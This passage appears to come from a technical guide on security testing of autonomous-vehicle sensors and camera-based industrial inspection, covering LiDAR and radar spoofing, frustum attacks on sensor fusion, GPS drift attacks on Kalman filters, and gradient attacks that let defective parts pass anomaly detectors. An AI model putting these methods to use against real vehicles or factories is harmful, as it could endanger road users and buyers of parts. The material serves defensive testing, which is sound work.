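Removing points across a 20° sector hid the vehicle almost every time, because the simulation deleted every point in the sector. At 60°, it deleted 90% of the points, and PTT still found the vehicle half the time. Sato and colleagues found that at least 95% of a pedestrian's points had to vanish to fool the detector completely. Sensor designers could therefore make these attacks much less effective by preserving even a tenth of the points.

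An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the weakness to injected phantoms. MSF-8f detected 54% of the large stationary phantoms as real objects, yet its accuracy score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, since one phantom makes little difference among all the real objects. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't fix the problem, because for most detectors at least a fifth of the phantom detections had confidence above 0.7.

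### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data are better at resisting removal attacks but worse at resisting injection attacks. PTT, the best detector on clean data, had the lowest removal rate at 60° and the second-highest injection rate for large stationary phantoms. Across all nine detectors, those more resistant to one attack tended to be less resistant to the other (R² = 0.87).

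The number of frames a detector uses seems to explain the injection results better than its clean score does. DSVT and MSF-8f have almost the same clean score, but the single-frame DSVT accepted 37% of the large stationary phantoms, while the multi-frame MSF-8f accepted 54%. But the four multi-frame detectors are closely related, since MSF and PTT both start from candidate objects found by CenterPoint-4f. This makes the results from the nine detectors weaker evidence for a general rule than they appear.

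The researchers blame a training practice called ground-truth sampling, in which developers copy labelled vehicles from one scene and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. The pasted vehicles can violate the physics of a scan, for instance by appearing where a wall should block them. A detector trained this way may learn to accept any cluster of points shaped like a car, including the fake clusters that an injection attack creates.

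The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The multi-frame detectors relied mostly on the current frame, which counts against the main alternative, that errors build up in a detector's memory of earlier frames. Under a 40° removal attack, CenterPoint-4f's miss rate rose to about 47% on the first attacked frame and 90% by the fourth. It dropped to about 15% on the first clean frame, although the three frames before it were corrupted.

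They also gave PHiM a module that predicts which space should be occupied and filters out points that don't fit. The miss rate for 60° removal fell from 86.8% to 82.3%, but injection succeeded more often in five of six settings, with an average increase of about 2.4 percentage points across all six. They took this as support for the view that the training data was to blame, because the module works within a single frame, so errors can't build up over time.

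A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted vehicles, but the paper doesn't report one. The benchmark may also exaggerate the effect, because its phantoms are made in much the same way as the pasted training examples. A real spoofer's points would contain timing errors absent from both the phantoms and the training examples.

### Checking shadows behind objects

A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow behind it, an area with no readings. Defences such as CARLO and ShadowCatcher use this kind of evidence to reject false objects. If the sensor still measures the road behind a supposed car, the car is probably not real.

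The check works best against sparse phantoms. If the sensor keeps only one return per direction, each false point replaces the real point behind it, so a dense phantom creates its own shadow. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, an attack that kept its false points consistent with the camera image also got past both defences.

An attacker can also fake the shadow alone. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror sheet on the road, which left a gap in the point cloud that a detector mistook for a car. They tested the attack at distances from 1 to 14 m and report that their defence, BB-Validator, had a 100% success rate. A tester should still try an adaptive attack on BB-Validator before relying on that figure.

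### Mirrors, interference and tape

An upright mirror can both remove and add LiDAR points. It reflects the laser away from the sensor, so the mirror may produce no return. If the reflected light hits another object and comes back by the same route, that object appears behind the mirror, at a range equal to the distance from the sensor to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. Fingerprinting can't detect this, because the pulse came from the sensor.

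*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) found that mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, corrupted its map of free space around the car and caused hazardous driving. Part of the work used the CARLA simulator, with models based on measurements. Testers can reproduce the effect with ordinary glass and polished metal, which vehicles also encounter when there is no attacker. An object's shape also matters because tilted surfaces can reflect most of the light away from the sensor.

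In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked the electronics instead of the light path. They found that electromagnetic interference could enter the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts, even in units that had passed strict compatibility tests. Those tests check that a product works near ordinary electrical equipment, not that it resists a signal designed to disrupt it. Shielding and filtering are the obvious countermeasures, but testers have to measure their effect with deliberate interference. Monitoring sensors can't serve as an independent alarm if the same interference affects them.

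Putting tape on the sensor window requires physical contact with the vehicle. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented at VehicleSec 2026. The attack covers a LiDAR or camera with a specific tape. Laskov gives no success rates. Any covering that bends the light would make a LiDAR report false directions, because it calculates direction from where it aimed each pulse.

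The pulses are again genuine, so random timing and fingerprints don't help. Inspecting the window before each trip would catch visible tape. The vehicle could also check whether fixed objects in its depot appear in the right places, although this would miss tape applied later.

### Radar chirps and false echoes

Most automotive radars send out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The radar mixes the two signals to produce a beat signal at the difference between their frequencies, f_b. If the frequency rises at a rate S, the range is

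R = c·f_b / (2S).

If the radar's frequency rises by 10 MHz per microsecond and the echo returns after 0.2 microseconds, the transmitted and received frequencies differ by 2 MHz and the object is 30 m away. The radar also compares the echoes of successive chirps to measure speed.

To create a false object, an attacker needs a signal whose frequency rises at the same rate as the radar's chirp. This produces a steady beat, which the radar registers as an object. Delaying the signal by 0.1 microseconds moves the false object 15 m further away. A signal that rises at a different rate spreads across many beat frequencies as noise, which can mask a weak echo such as a pedestrian's, so an attacker may not need to match the chirp to hide an object.

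The radar can vary the timing and slope of its chirps, so that an attacker who has learned the pattern can't predict the next one. This doesn't stop an attacker who receives each chirp and sends it straight back, because the copy contains the same variations. Delay alone puts the false object behind the attacker, as with LiDAR. But a radar calculates range from frequency, so shifting the copy's frequency can make the object look closer. Varying the chirps also doesn't protect against noise.

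The radar can also compare the measured speed with the change in range. An object that moves from 30 m to 20 m away in one second should have a measured closing speed of 10 m/s. This check catches a crude phantom, but not one whose range and speed the attacker has made consistent.

Direction is harder to fake because the false signal arrives from the transmitter's position. A transmitter 2 m to the side of the car's path is about 11° off centre at 10 m but about 2° at 50 m. At 50 m, a radar with coarse angular resolution may place the phantom in the car's lane.

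Published trials are less useful for testing radar than for testing LiDAR. Khan and colleagues cite attacks that used radio signals to manipulate a radar's raw input, making it misdetect obstacles, but few of the studies in their review concern radar. A radar test plan therefore has to rely more on radar physics and on measurements of the vehicle's own unit.

### Setting up a test

A test of either sensor needs at least three runs: one with no attack device, one with the device in place but switched off, and one with the device sending an untimed signal of the same average power as the attack. The second run shows whether the device itself reflects or blocks anything. The third shows whether the error depends on timing or would occur with any strong signal. Testers should compare all three at each distance, for reasons the AT128 results show.

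Testers should save the raw returns as well as the finished point cloud, since a sensor may discard the evidence of an attack. Sato and colleagues point out that their flood leaves a distinctive random scatter, which software could detect. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also discusses detecting such attacks. For each run, testers should record whether the system raised an alarm and, if so, how long before the vehicle reached its last safe stopping point. They should also record processing time, because Zhang, Luo and colleagues list attacks that use false points to delay detection.

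Laser tests need protective eyewear and a closed site. Radio tests should take place in a shielded room until the tester knows how far the signal travels. For the first moving runs, a human can drive while testers record what the automated system would have done, as long as the report doesn't count a decision to brake as actual braking.

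## Testing systems that combine several sensors

A spoofed LiDAR echo leaves the camera image unchanged, so a car with both sensors has evidence against a phantom obstacle. Whether that evidence helps depends on how the car's software combines data from the two sensors.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, the camera and the LiDAR each have their own detector, and the software compares the finished detections. Khan and colleagues give the usual matching rule in their review. The software projects the LiDAR's three-dimensional box b_L onto the image and pairs it with a camera box b_C if

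IoU( Proj(b_L), b_C ) > τ,

where IoU, "intersection over union", is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

In early fusion, the software combines data or features from the sensors before it detects any objects. One common version projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, looks up the visual features at that pixel and attaches them to the point. A single network then detects objects in the enriched point cloud. This requires precise calibration, because a small misalignment gives points the features of whatever is next to them.

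A spoofer might add a car-shaped cluster of LiDAR points 20 m ahead on an empty road. With late fusion, the LiDAR detector reports a car, the camera detector reports nothing, and a rule has to resolve the disagreement. If the rule requires both sensors to detect an object, the vehicle ignores the phantom, but an attacker can hide a real obstacle by making either sensor miss it. If one detection is enough, the attacker has to make both sensors miss the obstacle, but the vehicle brakes for the phantom.

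With early fusion, the network receives points in the shape of a car, each with the visual features of bare asphalt. No written rule covers this case, so the result depends on what the network learned in training. A tester sees only one list of objects, with no record that the sensors disagreed.

### How much protection a second sensor gives

The argument for sensor fusion as a defence is that an attacker has to deceive several sensors consistently. As long as one sensor is correct, an algorithm could in principle rely on it, but it would first have to identify which one is correct.

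In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested camera-LiDAR fusion on KITTI, a public driving dataset. They added up to 200 false LiDAR points per scene without considering what the camera recorded. Detectors that used only LiDAR often accepted the resulting false objects as real at close range. Three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors generally accepted fewer than 5% of them. The fourth, EPNET, accepted more, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

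Sensor fusion works quite well against an attacker who ignores the camera, but not in every design. The camera-LiDAR detector in the ATLAS benchmark accepted 37% of large stationary phantoms as real, no fewer than comparable LiDAR-only detectors did.

### False points that agree with the camera

A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a car it detects could be anywhere inside a pyramid of space that starts at the lens and widens through the edges of the car's bounding box in the image. A section of this pyramid is called a frustum. In a frustum attack, the attacker places false LiDAR points inside this space, in front of or behind a real car. The false points are at the wrong distance, but they project onto the car's image, so the matching rule pairs them with the genuine camera detection.

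In one example, Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 randomly scattered points 7 m behind a car 25 m away. The real car had 238 points, but the fusion detector reported it at the location of the false ones. Random scatter worked about as well as points copied from a real car's outline, so the attacker doesn't need precise control over each point.

They then simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, using 2 to 200 points at distances from 10 m in front of the target car to 30 m behind it. Nearly every target between 15 and 40 m away was "attackable", meaning at least one combination of point count and distance created a false object. This result assumes the attacker always picks the right combination, so it is not the success rate of a single attempt. Hiding the real car was harder. At 35 m, some combination hid about half of the cars from every detector except EPNET.

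The shadow checks described earlier mostly failed. At least 92% of the successful attacks got past CARLO. Across the four fusion detectors, ShadowCatcher missed 58% to 91% of the attacks and rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, which would make it unusable on a road.

There is much less physical evidence. Hallyburton and colleagues placed a spoofer behind a target car and moved false points towards and away from it in the scan of a real LiDAR. The spoofer and the LiDAR were stationary, although the target car moved in one test. The tests showed that a spoofer can put the points in the right place, but not that an attacker could keep them there while following a moving vehicle.

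The effects on driving were shown only in software. At a simulated junction, ten successive clusters made a false car appear to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another test, the team altered recorded sensor data, ran Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, on it and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator. The simulated car braked hard and stopped in its lane. Radar or a stereo camera could provide a second measurement of distance, so a test of this attack should include them if the vehicle has them.

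### One object that misleads both sensors

An attacker can also avoid having to coordinate two signals by changing an object's shape, which affects both the image and the LiDAR points. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm along each axis. They had full knowledge of both detectors and searched for the shape that minimised the sum of the two confidence scores, with a penalty for rough surfaces that would be hard to print.

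An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object. No late-fusion rule can recover an object that neither detector reports, so the result doesn't depend on which rule a car uses.

In 100 recorded scenes per object, with the object added digitally 7 m ahead, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time for every combination of object and detectors. With the cone, it succeeded in all 100 scenes. Random dents of about the same size worked only 8% of the time, so slight damage alone does not usually hide a cone. Shapes designed for one pair of detectors worked on other pairs about 75% of the time, but the detectors came from only two open-source driving systems, so this is little evidence of how well the shapes would work on an unknown production car.

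To test the LiDAR alone, the team printed a full-size cube with 75 cm sides and drove around it. The detector found the cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a cone printed at less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found a plain cone at 19 of the 20.

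Those 20 positions correspond to a full-size cone 3 to 3.5 m away. Cao and colleagues give 7 m as the braking distance at 25 mph, so the only physical test of both sensors covered distances too short for a car at that speed to stop. The evidence for longer distances is digital. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped in all 100 runs with a plain cone.

The best defence tested, which smoothed the inputs, still let the attack succeed 66% of the time. The study didn't cover early fusion. Its method could be applied there, but the search would then have to lower the combined network's score.

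### The coordinated phantom of April 2026

To make a nonexistent object appear to both a car's camera and its LiDAR, an attacker needs to create a false image and a false cluster of points at the same place and time. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes creating the image with an infrared projector and the points with a LiDAR spoofer. The two signals would have to arrive within the same fusion cycle, typically tens of milliseconds, and the attacker would need to estimate how the camera and LiDAR are aligned. Both signals would also have to follow the car as it moved.

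Khan and Hasan simulated the attack by pasting pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 m ahead of the vehicle, and inserting matching points into the LiDAR data. They did not build a physical version. The detector reported the phantom object with confidence above 0.5 in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

The study by Khan and Hasan is a larger version of the single simulated scene in the review by Khan and colleagues, and it has the same weakness. Its detector is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only model. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the points before detection, but they report no run with only the false points or only the false picture. The combined attack succeeded in about 85% of scenes. If the false points alone would have succeeded as often, the false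 picture contributed nothing. The result shows that the tested pipeline accepts realistic inserted objects, but it does not show that coordinating the false points and picture defeated its sensor fusion.

### How a false position enters the estimate

A car also combines sensors to work out where it is. Most vehicles use a Kalman filter to combine satellite positioning, LiDAR map matching and motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The filter repeatedly predicts the car's new position from the previous one and the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with the next measurement.

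In one dimension, if the prediction is x and the measurement is z, the new estimate is

x + K·(z − x), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and R is the variance assigned to the measurement. The gain K is the share of the residual, z − x, that the filter adds to its estimate.

Suppose a spoofer shifts a vehicle's satellite position reading 1 m to the right. If the variance of the filter's prediction is P = 0.04 m² and the variance assigned to the satellite measurement is R = 0.01 m², the gain is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, and the estimate moves 0.8 m. If the values are swapped, the gain is 0.2 and the estimate moves only 0.2 m. The same false signal therefore moves the estimate four times as far when the prediction is uncertain and the satellite measurement is assumed to be precise.

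This example leaves out a safeguard. Most such filters reject a measurement as an outlier if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

The 1 m offset scores 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the filter would reject it in both cases. The largest offset that passes is about 0.44 m, which moves the estimate 0.35 m in the first case and 0.09 m in the second. As the filter's estimate becomes more uncertain, the filter accepts larger errors and gives them more weight. If P rises to 0.29 while R stays at 0.01, the 1 m offset scores only 3.3, passes, and moves the estimate 0.97 m.

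### Drift attacks on fused positioning

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, looked for such moments in Apollo's positioning filter. They first searched for the most damaging sequence of false satellite positions in each ten-second window of a recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, even these sequences moved the position estimate less than the 0.895 m needed to take a car off a local road. The filter received five LiDAR positions for every satellite position, and the LiDAR positions pulled the estimate back.

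In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 m. The prediction was uncertain, the LiDAR positions had been assigned a high variance, or both, so the false satellite positions moved the estimate further than the LiDAR could correct. Eventually the correct LiDAR positions were so far from the estimate that the filter rejected them as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It never occurred on artificial data without sensor noise, where the largest error was under 8 cm, so a test on clean simulated data would miss the weakness.

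The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty directly, only how it affects the car's steering. If the estimate drifts right, the car steers left to get back to what it calculates as the centre of the lane. In the proposed attack, FusionRipper, an attacker follows the car and applies a small constant offset until the car drifts noticeably within its lane, then increases the offset rapidly.

On each of six recorded drives, FusionRipper attacks lasting up to two minutes produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and large enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. On one of the drives, random offsets succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, so the timing and growth of the offsets clearly matter. Most ten-second attacks failed, but a longer attack has more chances to meet a vulnerable period, so a short test could easily miss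 the vulnerability.

The headline rates come from trying many attack settings on each drive and keeping the best. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance, the average rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. They also inserted the false positions into recorded data rather than attacking a moving car. For five of the six drives, they lacked the map that the LiDAR system needed, so they gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions. This probably made the attack harder, since LiDAR errors are one of the things that help it succeed.

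### Checking position against the lane

Many self-driving systems use the position estimate, not the camera, to tell whether the car is leaving its lane. Later defences add a camera check. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced LD³, which compares the position estimate with detected lane markings and stops the car within its lane if the two don't match. On recorded drives, it detected the existing attack every time with no false alarms. Its developers also tested it with Apollo and Autoware, in simulation and on physical vehicles.

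Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, similarly compare the camera's view of the lane with a detailed map. If the comparison reveals an attack, their system recovers the vehicle's position by combining several sources with another type of Kalman filter. They tested the system in the CARLA simulator and on a public dataset.

LD³'s perfect detection rate applies to an attack designed before the defence. An adaptive attacker could also alter the lane markings, as in the road-patch attack described earlier, so that the camera's readings match the false position. Even if the markings are unaltered, a disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) makes this point about comparing sensors in general, and proposes using roadside equipment to detect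 and correct false positions. The equipment gives the car a reference outside its own sensors, but only on roads where it is installed.

### False motion readings

A false motion reading enters the Kalman filter through the prediction, where the outlier test doesn't check it. The false reading can also make a correct satellite position look like an outlier. If nothing corrects it, a constant acceleration error of a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. An acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² therefore shifts the position by 5 cm after one second and 5 m after ten.

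Other sensors normally correct an error in the motion readings early. Using artificial data, Shen and colleagues found that false accelerations could increase the damage from satellite spoofing. On a recorded drive, however, natural variation in the motion readings had no statistically significant link with take-over. Errors in the motion readings are more dangerous in tunnels and other places without satellite signals, because the car relies more on its motion sensors there. A test should add a small constant error to the motion readings while satellite positioning is available, then repeat the run with the satellite signals blocked.

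### False reports from other cars

Connected cars can share raw sensor data, features computed by a neural network, or a list of detected objects. This helps when a lorry blocks one car's view. But a compromised car can report a nonexistent object or omit a real one without tampering with the receiving car's sensors.

Most defences compare the cars' reports and give less weight to a car whose reports conflict with the others. CAD compares maps of which areas each car observed as free or occupied, while MATE adjusts a trust score for each car over ten frames. The comparison helps most when several uncompromised cars can see the same place. If only one other car can see behind the lorry, its report can't be checked against another.

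*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that makes these defences flag a car that is accurately reporting its sensor readings. The attack uses a physical object that a LiDAR detects from the side but tends to miss from directly behind. One design has two parallel boards with a gap between them, so laser pulses from behind pass through. The car behind reports empty space while the others report an object. Each report matches what that car's LiDAR detected, but the defence treats the car behind as the source of false data.

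The attack made defences flag or suppress the honest car in up to 87.76% of scenarios, and lowered the average precision of detection by up to 6 percentage points. The definition of success varies by defence, however, and for CAD the attack counted as successful if the defence reported a conflict at the object's location. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and the defence when designing the object.

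These results come from simulated LiDAR returns in two existing datasets, one simulated and one recorded on real roads. The physical tests used full-size prototypes in front of a stationary LiDAR, and miniature prints of the optimised shapes. These tests confirmed that the objects look different to a LiDAR from different directions, but they did not include a group of connected cars driving past an object.

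Liu and colleagues propose that each car run the same check on its own data and mark doubtful areas. The other cars then ignore those areas when they judge that car's reliability. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, depending on the case. A similar problem can occur within one car. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points behind real cars 50 m away, and CARLO then rejected more than 40% of the real cars as phantoms. Tests of any consistency check should therefore count how often it excludes a correct source.

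### Corrupting one source, then two

The following runs test whether the system reports vehicles that are not there. They use the same scene, first with recorded data and then, for the cases that cause errors, on a closed track.

| Run | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Empty road | Empty road |
| Camera only | False vehicle | Empty road |
| LiDAR only | Empty road | False vehicle |
| Both, consistent | False vehicle | False vehicle at the same place |
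| Frustum | Real vehicle | Real vehicle, plus false points behind it |

For each run, testers should record what each detector reported, what the combined system reported and what the car did. With early fusion there may be no separate detections to record, which makes the single-sensor runs more important. The contribution of coordination is

G = P(accepts | both) − max{ P(accepts | camera only), P(accepts | LiDAR only) }.

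If the system accepts 85% of consistent phantoms and 83% of LiDAR-only ones, G is 2 percentage points, and the camera offers almost no protection. If the rates are 85% and 5%, fusion stops most single-sensor attacks but fails against a coordinated one. In the frustum run, testers should separately count how often the real vehicle disappears or moves. They should then repeat the series with a real obstacle hidden from one sensor and from both, because the rule that rejects a phantom may also reject the obstacle.

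To test positioning, testers can shift the satellite position alone, then shift the lane evidence by the same amount. They can divide the change in the position estimate by the injected offset to measure how far the system followed the false source. This ratio would be 0.8 in the first Kalman example without the outlier test. Each run should last at least two minutes and use recorded sensor noise. To test shared perception, testers can have one car send a false report, then have two cars send matching false reports while a third reports the truth.

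Testers also need a log of every measurement or report that the system rejected, because a record of final positions shows a drift but not whether the system discarded the false satellite positions or the correct LiDAR ones.

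## Testing visual inspection against altered parts and images

A car can compare one sensor with another, but many inspection stations rely on cameras alone and limit errors by controlling what the cameras record. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread Defect* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a station for screw threads. A clamp holds the part while a motor moves it. A ring of LEDs lights the inside of the thread, and an LED panel lights the outside. A small computer triggers each picture and sends it to another machine, which runs the defect detector.

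An attack on a visual inspection station may need to work in only one camera view, but the attacker first has to get access to the part, the lens, the lamps or the image file.

### Four points of entry

| Point of entry | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Marks, coating or texture on chosen parts | The inspection may flag the alteration itself |
| Lens | A film, smear or pattern in every image | It affects sound parts as well as defective ones |
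| Lighting | Brightness, colour, angle or timing | It affects every part unless the attacker can switch it |
| Image file | Any pixel of any chosen image | It requires access to the camera link, computer or storage |

A supplier can alter parts without entering the factory, while the other three points of entry usually require an insider or an intruder. A tester can check the lens and lamps by running a known defective part past the camera each shift. If the station accepts that part, something in the set-up has changed. This check won't reveal a mark on a supplier's part or a change to selected files.

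The published examples of lens and light attacks come from fields other than industrial inspection. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes a translucent patch on a camera lens that stopped a driving system from detecting a traffic sign. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that surrounding light often spoils attacks that use projected light or lasers. An inspection enclosure shuts out most surrounding light, so this would be less of an obstacle for an attacker with access to the lamps.

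An attacker who can rewrite the image file has the most control but less need for subtle attacks. They could replace the file with a stored picture of a sound part without knowing anything about the model. Altering the genuine picture is useful mainly when a repeated image or a wrong serial number would attract attention.

### Lowering an anomaly score step by step

Many anomaly detectors compare small squares of an image with squares from images of sound parts. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) describes an attack on a detector that divides each image into 1,024 squares. A pretrained network, DINOv2, converts each square into a list of numbers. The detector then finds the most similar square in a few reference images and measures how much the two differ. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these differences,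 so whether a part passes depends on about ten squares.

With this kind of score, false rejects should be easier to cause than escapes. An attacker can get a sound part rejected by making about ten squares look strange, anywhere on the part, whereas hiding a large defect requires making nearly all the squares covering it look ordinary. The published results don't separate false rejects from escapes.

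The attack works by repeated small changes. If a(x) is the anomaly score of image x, each step computes

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + y·η·sign(∇a(x_t)) ).

The gradient ∇a gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and the sign function keeps only the sign of that effect. The attacker sets y to −1 to lower the score of a defective part, or to +1 to raise the score of a sound part. Every pixel changes by the step size η. The clip function then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range.

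Suppose a line rejects parts that score above 0.50, a scratched part scores 0.62, and only two pixels in its image are altered. Brightening pixel A by one level raises the score by 0.010, and brightening pixel B by one level lowers it by 0.006. With η = 2 levels, each step darkens A by two levels and brightens B by two, which lowers the score by 0.032. The score falls to 0.588, 0.556, 0.524 and then 0.492, so the part passes after four steps, when each pixel has changed by eight levels. With a limit of six levels, the score would have stopped at 0.524 and the part would still have been rejected.

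As long as these effects stay constant, the largest change in the score is ε multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the pixels' effects. In the example, this is 8 × 0.016 = 0.128. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 200,000 pixels, so the total can be large even if each pixel's effect is small. In practice the effects change as the image changes, so the attacker recalculates them at each step.

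A square's closest match can switch abruptly from one reference square to another, which makes the gradient unreliable. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network on 50 extra images of sound parts to predict the differences, and used its gradient instead. The network's predictions followed the real differences closely, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every product category. An insider with the reference images could do the same.

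### What the benchmark results measure

The table gives results on three public datasets: MVTec AD (15 categories of objects and materials), VisA (12) and MPDD (six). Results are in AUROC, the ranking measure introduced earlier, where 50% is no better than guessing. Under a limit of 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
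|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | MVTec AD | 2/255 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| PatchCore | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| ReContrast | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| GeneralAD | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 99.2% | 13.7% |
| DINOv2, four reference images | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, four reference images | VisA | 8/255 | 91.2% | 24.9% |
| DINOv2, four reference images | MPDD | 8/255 | 78.7% | 32.1% |

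Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) report the 2/255 result in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, and Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) report the next three in *PatchGuard*. Both teams ran the attack for 1,000 steps. Khan and Krawczyk, who produced the DINOv2 results, used 20 steps, which may partly explain why their detector appears less fragile.

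These figures do not measure how many defective parts would pass inspection. The researchers altered every test image, lowering the scores of defective parts and raising those of sound ones. An attacker who wants defective parts to pass would alter only their images. Suppose every defective part scores 0.60, every sound part scores 0.40, and an attack can move any score by 0.11. If the attacker alters both groups of images, defective parts score 0.49 and sound ones 0.51, and AUROC falls from 100% to zero. If the attacker alters only the images of defective parts, AUROC stays at 100%. Every defective part then passes if the threshold is 0.50, but none do if it is 0.45.

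The benchmarks show that changes too small for most people to notice can reverse a detector's ranking of parts. To measure the effect on a production line, testers should alter only the defective parts, keep the production threshold, and count how many of those parts the detector rejects before the attack but accepts after it.

### Attacks on detectors that locate and classify defects

An attacker can try to make a supervised defect detector lower a bounding box's confidence until the box disappears, move the box away from the defect, or label the defect as a type that is acceptable on the production line. Much as in an attack on an anomaly score, the attacker chooses a target output and measures how far the current output is from it. They adjust the pixels slightly to reduce that distance, run the detector again and repeat.

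García, García and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, altered images to make the detector return an empty list, with no defect locations or labels. They chose this target because missed defects were their main concern. They could not target a wrong label because their 5,000 images of defective laser welds had only one defect class. They used the altered images to retrain the detector but did not report its accuracy under attack.

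In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered the pixels of images showing four types of surface defect in steel. They measured mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the real defect by at least half.

| Size of change | Crazing | Inclusion | Rolled-in scale | Scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
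| None | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the smallest of these changes is larger than 8/255 (about 0.03). Yet the detector lost far less accuracy than the anomaly detectors did. It may have been harder to fool, or the attack may have been weak. Jiang and colleagues don't say which method produced the changes, so the table is poor evidence that supervised detectors are safer.

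There is even less evidence on circuit boards. In *SHIELD-PCB* (2024), Ghosh, Roy and colleagues trained a model to sort components such as resistors and capacitors into 20 classes, not to find defects. They retrained it on altered images and added a filter to discard suspicious ones. They report high accuracy for most classes on the images that passed the filter, but their summary of the results gives neither the size of the change nor the accuracy before and after. A factory would also need to know how many images of good boards the filter discarded, since a person would have to inspect those boards.

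In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues found that small changes to images of screws, nuts and washers lowered a classifier's accuracy and confidence, though people could still identify the parts. Human review is therefore a plausible safeguard against false rejects. It is less effective at catching defective parts that the model passes, because people normally review only the parts that the model flags.

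### Hardening and its cost in ordinary accuracy

Developers usually make a model more robust through adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. This works poorly for standard anomaly detectors, which never train on defective parts and so can't learn to recognise altered images of them. Nafez and colleagues retrained six such detectors on attacked images from MVTec AD. The detectors' AUROC reached only 5% to 27% under attack and fell to between 83% and 94% on unaltered images.

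More successful methods create artificial defects by distorting images of sound parts, then train on altered versions of both the sound and the distorted images. Mirzaei and colleagues cut, rotated, blurred or rearranged the images and used a statistical test to discard any that still looked sound. When trained without artificial defects, their model, COBRA, scored 57.6% on unaltered images and 10.8% under attack. Nafez and colleagues distorted only areas likely to belong to the object, so their model, PatchGuard, also learned where each defect was.

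Khan and Krawczyk left the main network unchanged. To defend it, they score eight slightly shifted copies of each image and take the median score for each area, because a shift of a few pixels disrupts an attack designed for one exact grid of squares. A small second network is meant to undo the attack's effect on the numbers that describe each square.

| Hardened model | Dataset | Limit ε | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
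|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | MVTec AD | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PatchGuard | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| PatchGuard | VisA | 8/255 | 88.5% | 74.3% |
| PatchGuard | MPDD | 8/255 | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| Shifted copies and second network | MVTec AD | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% |
| Shifted copies and second network | VisA | 8/255 | 89.5% | 61.8% |
| Shifted copies and second network | MPDD | 8/255 | 76.3% | 59.4% |

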